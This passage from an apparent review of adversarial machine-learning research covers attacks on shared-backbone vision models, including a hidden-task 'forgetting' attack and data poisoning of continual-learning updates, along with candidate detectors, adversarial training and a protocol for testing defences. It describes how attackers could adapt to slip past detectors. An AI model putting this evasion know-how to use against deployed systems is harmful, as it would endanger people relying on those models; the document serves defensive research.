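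Surprisingly, the best pairs for detecting attacks had similar architectures. An attack on one model in such a pair usually damaged the other too, but in a different way. For example, an attack on a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced its score on a standard accuracy measure from 30.2 to 0.18. The same attack reduced the score of a segmentation model with the same type of backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models reported objects that weren't there, but they reported different ones. When the architectures differed, the second model often kept working fairly well, so its output still partly matched the first one's.

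The adaptive attack uses PGD to maximise a weighted sum of both models' losses and the similarity between their proposed objects. The similarity term rewards inputs that make the two models' outputs agree.

| Attack | Object detection score | Segmentation score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Object detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
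| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Rewarding agreement raised the consistency score, but not to its clean level. Even with 99.5% of the weight on agreement, the AUC was 0.95.

This is a good result against an attacker who wants to disrupt the whole scene, but a smaller attack might be much harder to catch. In the example with 7 matches, if the attacker makes one pedestrian disappear from both outputs, 6 matches remain among 7 boxes and 9 masks, and the score drops only from 0.78 to 0.75. If the pedestrian disappears from the detector's output alone, the score is still 0.71. Neither change would stand out, although missing one real pedestrian could matter more than detecting twenty that aren't there.

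The method caught one local attack outside the lab. The researchers printed a stop sign designed to fool the object detector and drove a test car towards it. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised it, and the system logged an attack.

It's unclear how well these results apply to a shared-backbone model, because each task had its own model. In a shared model, both heads receive the same distorted features, which might make their mistakes more alike. Klingner and colleagues used a shared backbone, and when they attacked only depth at strength 8, their detector caught 64% of the attacked images on KITTI and all of them on Cityscapes. But their attack didn't try to keep segmentation correct, whereas a CF attack would.

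Comparing the heads' answers has a more basic problem for the face classifier, because a wrong answer from the smiling head doesn't contradict a right one from the hair head. A smiling person can have any hair colour, whereas a box and a mask should agree because they describe the same car.

### Labels with logical links

The owner can still look for contradictions if some labels restrict others. For example, a classifier that reports "vehicle" should also report a type of vehicle, such as "bicycle". In *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022) took such rules from a dictionary database and applied them to three classifiers that report everything they detect in a photograph.

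An attack that removed one label and held all the others fixed was easy to catch. It succeeded on 87–99% of images with a budget of about 1 on the 0–255 scale, but the rules exposed 84–95% of the successes. The researchers then changed the attack so that it also removed the linked labels, for instance "vehicle" along with "bicycle". The rules caught none of these attacks, which still succeeded at least 93% of the time. (The published figures don't say how often ordinary photographs break the rules.)

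A CF attacker resembles the attacker who was easy to catch, because both change a hidden answer and hold the visible ones fixed. A CF attacker also can't easily adapt, because they see neither the hidden answer nor the rule that links it to the visible ones. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that such rules are especially helpful when the attacker doesn't know them.

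Most facial attributes are only loosely linked. For example, a rule that flagged men with lipstick and women without it would flag about 11% of ordinary CelebA photographs, mostly of women. If lipstick is the hidden task and CF delta's mistakes are spread evenly, the rule would catch roughly 60% of attacked photographs. It might catch almost none under the plain CF attack, because the accuracies suggest that this attack leaves the lipstick head relying on gender, in which case its answers would match gender more closely than the true labels do.

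### An untested check: unusual confidence

The way the CF attack works suggests two further checks, though nobody seems to have tried either. One relies on the near-perfect accuracy that the attack often produces on the visible tasks. The owner can't measure accuracy on live photographs, but can see the confidence of each visible head's output. Very high confidence on every visible task at once could be a warning sign.

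The owner should use the heads' raw scores for this, because probabilities hide the difference. A raw score of 10 corresponds to a probability of 99.995%, and a score of 20 to 99.9999998%, so both look like certainty. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, attacked ordinary image classifiers and found that the probability reached 100% after a few steps, while the raw score kept rising beyond those of real images. They flag any score above

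Q3 + k(Q3 − Q1),

where a quarter of the correctly classified training images in that class score below Q1 and three quarters score below Q3. If Q1 is 4 and Q3 is 7 for black hair, k = 3 gives a threshold of 16. For a ResNet-50, this rule wrongly flagged 0.7% of real images with k = 1.5 and 0.009% with k = 3.

The CF attack may not produce scores that extreme. Fine-tuning hardly moved the visible scores in Zhe and colleagues' plots, so the plain CF attack may hardly move them either. CF delta's penalty probably moves them more, but mainly for photographs on which a visible head was wrong or unsure, because the usual loss for yes/no tasks pushes towards the right answer about 75 times more weakly at a score of 5 than at 0.

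The owner might therefore do better to measure each photograph's weakest visible answer. They would convert each score to a percentile among ordinary photographs with the same answer, then record the lowest percentile for each photograph. Most faces have at least one doubtful attribute, so few ordinary photographs would score high on every task. If a model had four visible tasks with independent scores, only 1 in 10,000 ordinary photographs would be in the top tenth on all four, but 1 in 16 would be above the median on all four. The check would therefore work only if the attack pushes the weak scores well above the median.

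Photographs from the training set and clear, well-lit portraits would cause false alarms. Real attributes are also correlated, so uniformly high scores are more common than these figures imply. Weak attacks might go undetected. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (2021) found high confidence after PGD, but low confidence after an attack that makes only slight changes.

This check would also, at best, catch only attackers who don't know about it, because it is quite easy to avoid. An attacker can compute the visible scores for the unaltered photograph, so they could replace the penalty with one that keeps the scores at those values. They could also stop rewarding a score once it leads by a chosen margin, which is already a setting in one of the attacks in Ozbulak and colleagues' experiments. Neither change should weaken the attack much, because extra confidence in the hair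 prediction does nothing to damage the smiling prediction.

### An untested check: movement along the feature shift

The other check looks for the movement that the attack needs. The owner fine-tunes a private copy of the backbone on the visible tasks, as the attacker does, and calculates its feature shift, Δ_own. When a new photograph z arrives, the owner computes

alignment = cos( B(z) − r, Δ_own ),

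where r is an estimate of the features that the photograph would have had without any alteration. When β is large, CF delta pushes the features as far as it can along the attacker's own shift, so the alignment should be high if the two shifts are similar.

r is hard to find because the owner never sees the unaltered photograph. At a gate, identification still works during a stealthy attack, so the operator can look up photographs from the same person's earlier visits, average their features to get r, and use the same photographs to calculate Δ_own. This fails if the visitor altered those photographs too. Without earlier photographs, the owner could try a slightly blurred copy of z, hoping that blurring undoes much of the alteration.

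Averaging the shift over all faces wouldn't work as well. Forgetting lowers the smiling score for smiling faces and raises it for unsmiling ones, so the changes would partly cancel out.

The owner would need to measure the alignment between ordinary visits and choose a threshold that only, say, 1% of them exceed. The most troublesome false alarms would come from people who smiled last time and aren't smiling now, because their features may move in a similar direction to the one the attack produces. Age and gender are easier to monitor because they rarely change between visits, so even a sudden change in the hidden head's answer would be suspicious.

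The check also depends on separate fine-tuning runs producing similar shifts. The attacker's shifts could differ from the owner's because the attacker has different data, may train for longer, and may leave out some of the visible tasks. The owner can test this before building anything else by fine-tuning several copies in different ways and comparing their shifts on the same photographs. If the shifts have little in common, the check will not work.

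This check should be harder to evade than one for high confidence. An attacker could fine-tune a second copy and penalise alignment with that copy's shift, but this would restrict the movement that damages the hidden task. They would have to find another direction that harms the hidden task but not the others, without being able to see the hidden head.

An attacker might still find a way around such a detector. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated or seriously weakened thirteen published defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested against attacks adapted to them. One effective way around detectors, as in Sabour and colleagues' attack, was to copy the internal features of a real image from another class closely enough that the resulting features looked natural. At the gate, the attacker would need a photograph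 that keeps the right identity but changes the hidden answer, which is difficult if they don't know the hidden task.

A fair test of either check should therefore include an attacker who knows exactly how the check works. It should also follow Mahmood and Elhamifar in counting an attack as successful only if it both breaks the hidden task and escapes detection, because a check still works if evading it makes the attack harmless.

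### Testing after every update

Poisoning is easier to detect in one respect, because the damage also affects ordinary photographs. The owner can keep a labelled test set for each task, away from anyone who supplies training data, and run every head on it after each update. Kluss and Bunzel measure forgetting as

forgetting of task i = accuracy just after learning i − accuracy now.

The owner should also compare each result with the one from the previous update to find which update caused a sudden drop. Comparing results over a longer period reveals many small losses that add up.

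Checking each task separately is important because poison can target just one, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. A 30-point loss on one task lowers the average across five tasks by only 6 points.

The test sets have to be large enough to detect a small drop in accuracy. With 1,000 photographs and an accuracy of 92%, the margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, so an attack that lowers accuracy by two points, as PACOL did on CIFAR-10, could be mistaken for random variation. With 10,000 photographs, the margin is about half a point.

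A real drop in performance on the old tasks doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data, because clean updates cause forgetting too. The owner could repeat the update from the same starting point with trusted data, or with different portions of the new data, to see whether the loss comes from one source. It may also help to look for new photographs whose gradients conflict unusually strongly with those of the old tasks, although an attacker who can poison much of the data can spread the harm over more photographs so that each one conflicts less.

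Ordinary test sets don't reveal backdoors, because the model still does well on images without the backdoor's pattern.

Tests also can't reveal damage to a task that the model hasn't learned yet, because there is no head to test. Kluss and Bunzel give the example of a cancer detection system that learns new types of cancer as researchers discover them. A poisoned update could pass every test on the known types and still make a future type harder to learn. Kluss and Bunzel describe detecting such damage as an open problem.

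An owner who already has data for the next task can test an update by training on that data twice, once from the current model and once from a copy saved before the update. If the older copy learns the task much better, the update is suspect. Without that data, the owner has to keep the old copy and make the comparison when the task arrives. The damage stays hidden until then, and once the task arrives, it may look as if the task is just difficult.

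## What would protect a shared-backbone model?

Nobody seems to have tested a defence against the CF attack. Zhe and colleagues did not test any, and ended their paper by asking whether defences built for visible tasks would also work for hidden ones. The evidence therefore comes from research on other attacks, and its relevance depends on which step of the CF attack a defence would block.

| What the attacker has to do | What might prevent it | Main weakness |
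|---|---|---|
| Get the deployed backbone | Keep it private, or train a public one further | Alterations made on an older version often still work |
| Make a copy forget the target task | Very little | The attacker decides how to train the copy |
| Find pixel changes that produce the wanted features | Adversarial training | It lowers ordinary accuracy and stops only some attacks |
| Get the deployed head to misread those features | A second head, or a separate backbone for that task | A second head may make the same mistake, and a second backbone is expensive |

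### Preventing forgetting

Methods that reduce forgetting, such as replaying old examples or adding penalties like EWC, don't stop the CF attack because they have to be applied during training, and in this attack the attacker does the training. Even if the owner used both methods at every update, an attacker could still make a copy of the backbone forget smiling by training it on hair and lipstick alone.

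Only a property of the backbone itself could make the attacker's copy forget less. In the lipstick results, the visible gender task probably kept the lipstick head's accuracy up, so the owner could try adding a visible task that needs the same features as smiling, such as detecting high cheekbones. This idea is untested. The attacker could leave cheekbones out of the fine-tuning as well, though this would probably damage that task and make the attack easier to notice. The defence is weak in any case, because CF delta lowered lipstick accuracy by 54.5 points even with gender as a visible task.

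These methods are more useful against poisoning, where the forgetting happens during the owner's own training. Suppose the owner adds the eyeglasses task but keeps smiling in the training loss, with clean photographs that outsiders can't touch. One step then changes the smiling loss by about

−η ( λ_smile ‖g_smile‖² + λ_glasses g_smile · g_glasses ).

The poison raises the smiling loss only if it makes the second term negative enough to outweigh the first. When the model is already good at smiling, g_smile is small, so even mild poison can do this. As the smiling loss rises, its gradient usually grows and counteracts the poison more strongly. Rehearsal should therefore limit the damage but not prevent it.

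Penalties on changing important weights give less protection. BrainWash more than doubled forgetting in a model that used EWC, one such penalty. Replay also gives an insider a new target, as the *Amnesia* experiments showed, so the owner has to control which stored examples the model rehearses.

### Training the backbone further

If an attacker has only an old copy of the backbone, images altered to fool that copy might not fool the model after further training. Kim and Lee (2025) tested this with ordinary adversarial attacks in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*. They trained networks in stages, adding new classes each time, and checked whether images altered using an earlier version fooled the final one.

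Kim and Lee used two datasets, handwritten digits split into five stages of two classes each and CIFAR-100 split into ten stages of ten. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the full brightness range for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. Besides iCaRL and ER-ACE, they used ER-AML, a close relative of ER-ACE, and GDumb, which retrains the network from scratch on a stored sample of the data.

The table gives the percentage of altered images that the final model misclassified. The single-step attack changes every pixel once, by the maximum amount allowed. AutoAttack runs four stronger attacks and keeps the first one that succeeds.

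| Data and method | Single step: first version | Single step: previous version | Single step: final model itself | AutoAttack: first version | AutoAttack: previous version | AutoAttack: final model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, iCaRL | 77.4 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 95.3 |
| Digits, GDumb | 7.6 | 11.6 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Digits, ER-ACE | 8.7 | 12.6 | 15.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 18.8 |
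| Digits, ER-AML | 2.0 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100, iCaRL | 69.7 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100, GDumb | 70.1 | 97.2 | 80.2 | 11.0 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ER-ACE | 83.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ER-AML | 73.2 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 27.3 | 37.5 | 83.5 |

(The paper's text credits the pair 69.7% and 83.6% to GDumb, but in its results table they belong to iCaRL.)

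On CIFAR-100, nine further rounds of training gave little protection against the single-step attack. AutoAttack transferred much less well, perhaps because it stops as soon as it fools the version it is attacking, so its changes fit that version closely. The owner gains little from this, since an attacker can use the single-step attack instead.

The columns aren't quite comparable, though. Kim and Lee counted only images that the final model had classified correctly, and only from classes that the attacker's version already knew, so on CIFAR-100 the first version's results cover 10 classes while the final model's cover 100. This may be why old alterations beat direct ones with ER-ACE (83.6% against 79.5%), as the oldest classes may be the easiest to break. A fairer test would compare all versions on the same ten classes.

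The digit results are harder to trust. Three of the four methods resisted even direct attacks, although undefended networks normally fail at this budget. With iCaRL, the single-step attack and 40-step PGD had success rates identical to three decimal places at all five stages, which is strange for attacks of different strength.

On digits, Kim and Lee also measured how similar each earlier version's parameters and features were to the final version's. The more similar they were, the closer the transferred attack came to the success rate of a direct one. However, each method has only a few versions, and the later ones have also been trained on more classes.

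Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions and the attacks' success rates were not. With iCaRL, 94.1% of alterations made on version 4 fooled version 5, but only 84.3% of those made on version 5 fooled version 4. Kim and Lee attribute the difference to the loss becoming more sensitive to small pixel changes at each stage.

They then tried three forms of adversarial training designed for continual learning, all on CIFAR-100:

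- TABA stores images that PGD can push across a decision boundary and blends them across tasks.
- FLAIR trains each new version to copy the old one's outputs, and to keep them stable under small alterations.
- FLAIR+ adds random image transformations to FLAIR.

All three defences reduced the success rates somewhat. But in Kim and Lee's example, the single-step attack still succeeded nearly half the time when it used the previous version. Without these defences, the rate was 73–97%.

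An attacker's copy of a public backbone may therefore still be useful for attacks after the owner has fine-tuned theirs. Heavier retraining may help more, since Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks through stand-in classifiers were much weaker when the owner had fine-tuned the whole network. The CF attack is also harder to carry out than the attacks in these experiments, which counted any wrong answer as a success. It has to stay hidden as well, and after an update it could easily still do damage but become noticeable.

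### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the search over pixels harder. At every training step, the owner attacks the current model and then trains it on the altered images with the correct labels:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average of max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(x + δ, y).

The owner has the smiling head, so adversarial training can include its loss. If that head gave the right answer under every alteration within the budget, no CF attack within that budget could succeed, whatever features it targeted. In practice, adversarial training falls well short of this because the search for the worst δ is imperfect and the model can't fit every altered image.

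It also lowers ordinary accuracy. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network on Cityscapes with and without it. The table shows their single-task models, with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. Houdini is an attack designed for segmentation.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score, clean images (higher is better) | 48.58 | 41.95 |
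| Segmentation score under Houdini | 5.04 | 17.05 |
| Depth error, clean images (lower is better) | 1.80 | 2.24 |
| Depth error under 100-step PGD | 10.8 | 2.85 |

Depth estimation became far more robust, but segmentation's clean score fell, and attacks still cut that lower score by more than half. Training segmentation and depth together raised both segmentation scores slightly, to 43.27 on clean images and 19.45 under the Houdini attack.

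The choice of training attack matters in a multi-task model. The simplest option is to add up the gradients of all the task losses, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that one task can dominate the sum. On the indoor scenes of NYUv2, an attack on the summed loss behaved much like an attack on segmentation alone. They instead divide each task's gradient by its current loss:

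direction = sign( Σ ∇_x L_i / L_i ).

If the depth loss is 2 and the segmentation loss is 0.5, the depth gradient counts half and the segmentation gradient counts double. This makes the attack maximise the average percentage increase in the losses. Training on these examples reduced the performance lost under attack from 47–106% to 6–29%. (A loss above 100% is possible for tasks measured by their error, which can more than double.)

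Attacks that hurt every task at once may still be the wrong training examples for this purpose. A CF attack breaks one task and leaves the others correct, so it may use alterations that an attack on every task rarely produces. The owner should probably also train on examples that target each task separately while leaving the others correct, and on examples from the CF attack itself. Nobody has tested whether this works.

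Adversarial training can also cause forgetting. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained text model, moved its parameters further from their original values when they put more weight on robustness. They reason that this happens because adversarial examples look unlike the pretraining data and adversarial training usually takes longer. They acknowledge that distance between parameters is an imperfect measure of forgetting, but their remedy gives some support to the idea that adversarial training causes it. The remedy rewards the model for keeping features that can still predict the original model's features. On film reviews under a word-substitution attack, BERT's accuracy was 38.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 74.8% with basic adversarial training and 77.2% with the remedy.

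Adversarially training a shared backbone on only the hair and lipstick tasks could therefore harm performance on the smiling task even more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The owner should include every task in the adversarial training.

The length of fine-tuning also affects robustness, even without adversarial training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models fine-tuned from a pretrained vision transformer in seven ways. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. They attribute the rise and fall to the model first reusing robust features from pretraining, then learning fragile ones that improve its ordinary accuracy.

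Stopping early would keep some of that robustness, but not enough to count as a defence. The attacks in this study had a budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the budget in the CF experiments, and still succeeded on about three quarters of the images when robustness was at its peak. Freezing the backbone and training only the head gave one of the worst combinations of accuracy and robustness on most of the datasets. Li and colleagues say the same of full fine-tuning, but their figures are more mixed. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning did better than two of the five methods that train only a small share of the parameters.

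### Do extra tasks make a model more robust?

Mao and colleagues argue that training a model on more tasks protects it. Their theory concerns an attacker who raises the average loss over M tasks. If the gradients of those losses with respect to the pixels are independent, average zero and have similar sizes, they partly cancel out, and the model's vulnerability is proportional to

1/√M.

By this formula, a model with four unrelated tasks is half as vulnerable as a model with one. Correlated tasks give less protection because their gradients cancel less. But the formula doesn't cover an attacker who wants to break one task and spare the others, since that attacker has no reason to average the losses.

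Their experiments did include attacks on a single task. They trained each of 11 indoor-scene tasks with each of the others as a helper, one at a time, and attacked the main task with a budget of 4. In 90 of the 110 pairs, the main task did better under attack with a helper than without one, and the average improvement over all pairs was about 10%. A model with a helper task can still do far worse under attack than on clean images. On Cityscapes, adding an image-reconstruction task raised the segmentation score under 100-step PGD from 10.15 to 11.22, while the clean score was 49.61.

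*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with 935 models and a wider range of attacks. It confirmed the benefit when the budget limits the overall length of the alteration. With a limit on each pixel, as in the CF experiments, extra tasks didn't reliably help at budgets above 4/255. In larger networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-152), 80% of the two-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than a single-task model was.

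The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Mao and colleagues ran their 110 comparisons at exactly 4/255. They also measured robustness differently. Mao and colleagues compared performance under attack, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues mainly used the relative increase in error:

(error under attack − clean error) / clean error.

Measuring an attack by the relative increase in error can make a better model look worse. If an attack raises one model's error from 0.20 to 0.60, the increase is 200%. If it raises another's from 0.30 to 0.66, the increase is only 120%, although the second model makes more errors both with and without the attack. This measure may therefore understate the benefit of an extra task that improves clean accuracy.

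Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more than the number, because some tasks make the whole model easier to attack. *GAT* (2023) builds on this by combining selected helper tasks with adversarial training. On a set of medical images, it raised the AUC under attack from 50%, no better than guessing, to 83%. On CIFAR-10, it beat eight other forms of adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was only 56.21%.

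The CF experiments used a budget of 8/255, which is in the range where extra tasks alone don't reliably protect the model. An owner may have other good reasons to add a task.

### Separating the sensitive task

The owner could instead give the smiling task its own backbone. Fine-tuning the shared backbone on hair and lipstick would reveal nothing about how the smiling model works. A poisoned eyeglasses update couldn't cause forgetting in the smiling model either, because it wouldn't change any of that model's parameters.

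Giving the smiling task its own network means training, storing and running a second one. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, while a linear yes/no head on top of it has 513. The smiling task also loses any benefit of being trained alongside the others, which could matter if it has few labelled photographs.

Even with a separate backbone, the smiling model can still be poisoned through its own data or attacked with alterations that transfer from the shared backbone. Transfer depends heavily on the architecture. Chen and colleagues attacked an object detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, using a budget of 16/255, and tested the altered images on other detectors, all trained on the same driving scenes.

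| Backbone of the detector | Clean score | Score on the altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the attacked model) | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| PVT, a vision transformer | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Swin, another vision transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 |

The deeper ResNet lost three quarters of its score, and the transformers lost roughly half. Chen and colleagues suggest that a different backbone for each task may be safer than a shared one. Their results support choosing a different type of network rather than just training a second ResNet, but they also show that separate backbones alone aren't enough at a large budget. The owner should also keep the second backbone private, because an attacker could target a public one directly.

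A compromise is to share the early layers and split the later ones. Zhang and colleagues compared models with different amounts of sharing on NYUv2. As sharing increased, attacks on one task did more damage to the others. The damage grew by a factor of 23 for attacks on segmentation, 1.9 for depth and 3.1 for surface normals, though the factor of 23 is probably so large because the damage was very small to begin with. More sharing helps an attacker who wants to damage the smiling task by attacking the lipstick task, but it may also make it harder to break smiling without disturbing lipstick. The results therefore suggest that separation helps against cross-task attacks, but they don't show how much partial separation would help against the CF attack.

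A second smile-detection head on the same backbone takes little extra compute, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Both heads would receive the same altered features, and they would probably rely on similar directions because they learned from the same clean features. Musso and colleagues trained a substitute head separately, and alterations made against it fooled a CLIP-based detector almost every time.

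The owner could train the second head on attacked photographs, if probes show that the features still hold enough information. But the attacker can then change β. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the signal along the main smiling direction by 10%. CF delta with β = 20 reverses the signal, and the second head can learn to use it with the opposite sign. With β = 10, the signal drops to zero, so the head can't use it. With β = 5, the signal keeps half its original value, and a head trained on the reversed signal gets the wrong answer. The second head would need training on many versions of the attack, and would have to learn to use other features that survive all of them.

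### How to test a defence

A convincing test would work like this:

1. Use separate photographs for training the model, fine-tuning the attacker's copy, tuning the defence and making the final attacks, so that memorised labels can't affect the results.
2. Measure every task's clean accuracy with and without the defence. A defence that costs smiling 20 points may be worse than the attack.
3. Make each task the target in turn, then hide closely correlated tasks together. Report the worst result as well as the average, because a defence could protect four tasks and leave the fifth exposed. The leave-one-out test can show which tasks to try first.
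4. Run the CF attack, CF delta with many values of β and γ, and an attack that simply pushes the features away from their original values. Also run PGD with full access to the target head. If CF breaks the task and PGD doesn't, the PGD attack is too weak to show that the defence works.
5. Give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and time to work around it. Ghamizi and colleagues found that adjusting the weights of the tasks made models much more robust to PGD, but the benefit disappeared against two attacks that adapt as they run. If the defence is a privately fine-tuned backbone, the attacker should get the public original and try crude attacks as well as strong ones, since the single-step attack often transferred better than AutoAttack.
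6. Count an attack as a success only if the target answer is wrong and every visible answer is right for the same photograph. Averages can hide the difference. If each of four visible tasks is right 95% of the time, all four may be right on as few as 80% of photographs.
7. Raise the budget until the attack breaks the target almost every time. If a larger budget does less damage, something is wrong with the attack. Repeat everything with several random seeds.

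A test of a defense against poisoning should assume that the attacker knows which penalty or replay method the owner uses and alters the training data to defeat it. The owner then tests the updated model on unaltered photographs for every task and checks how well it learns the next task.
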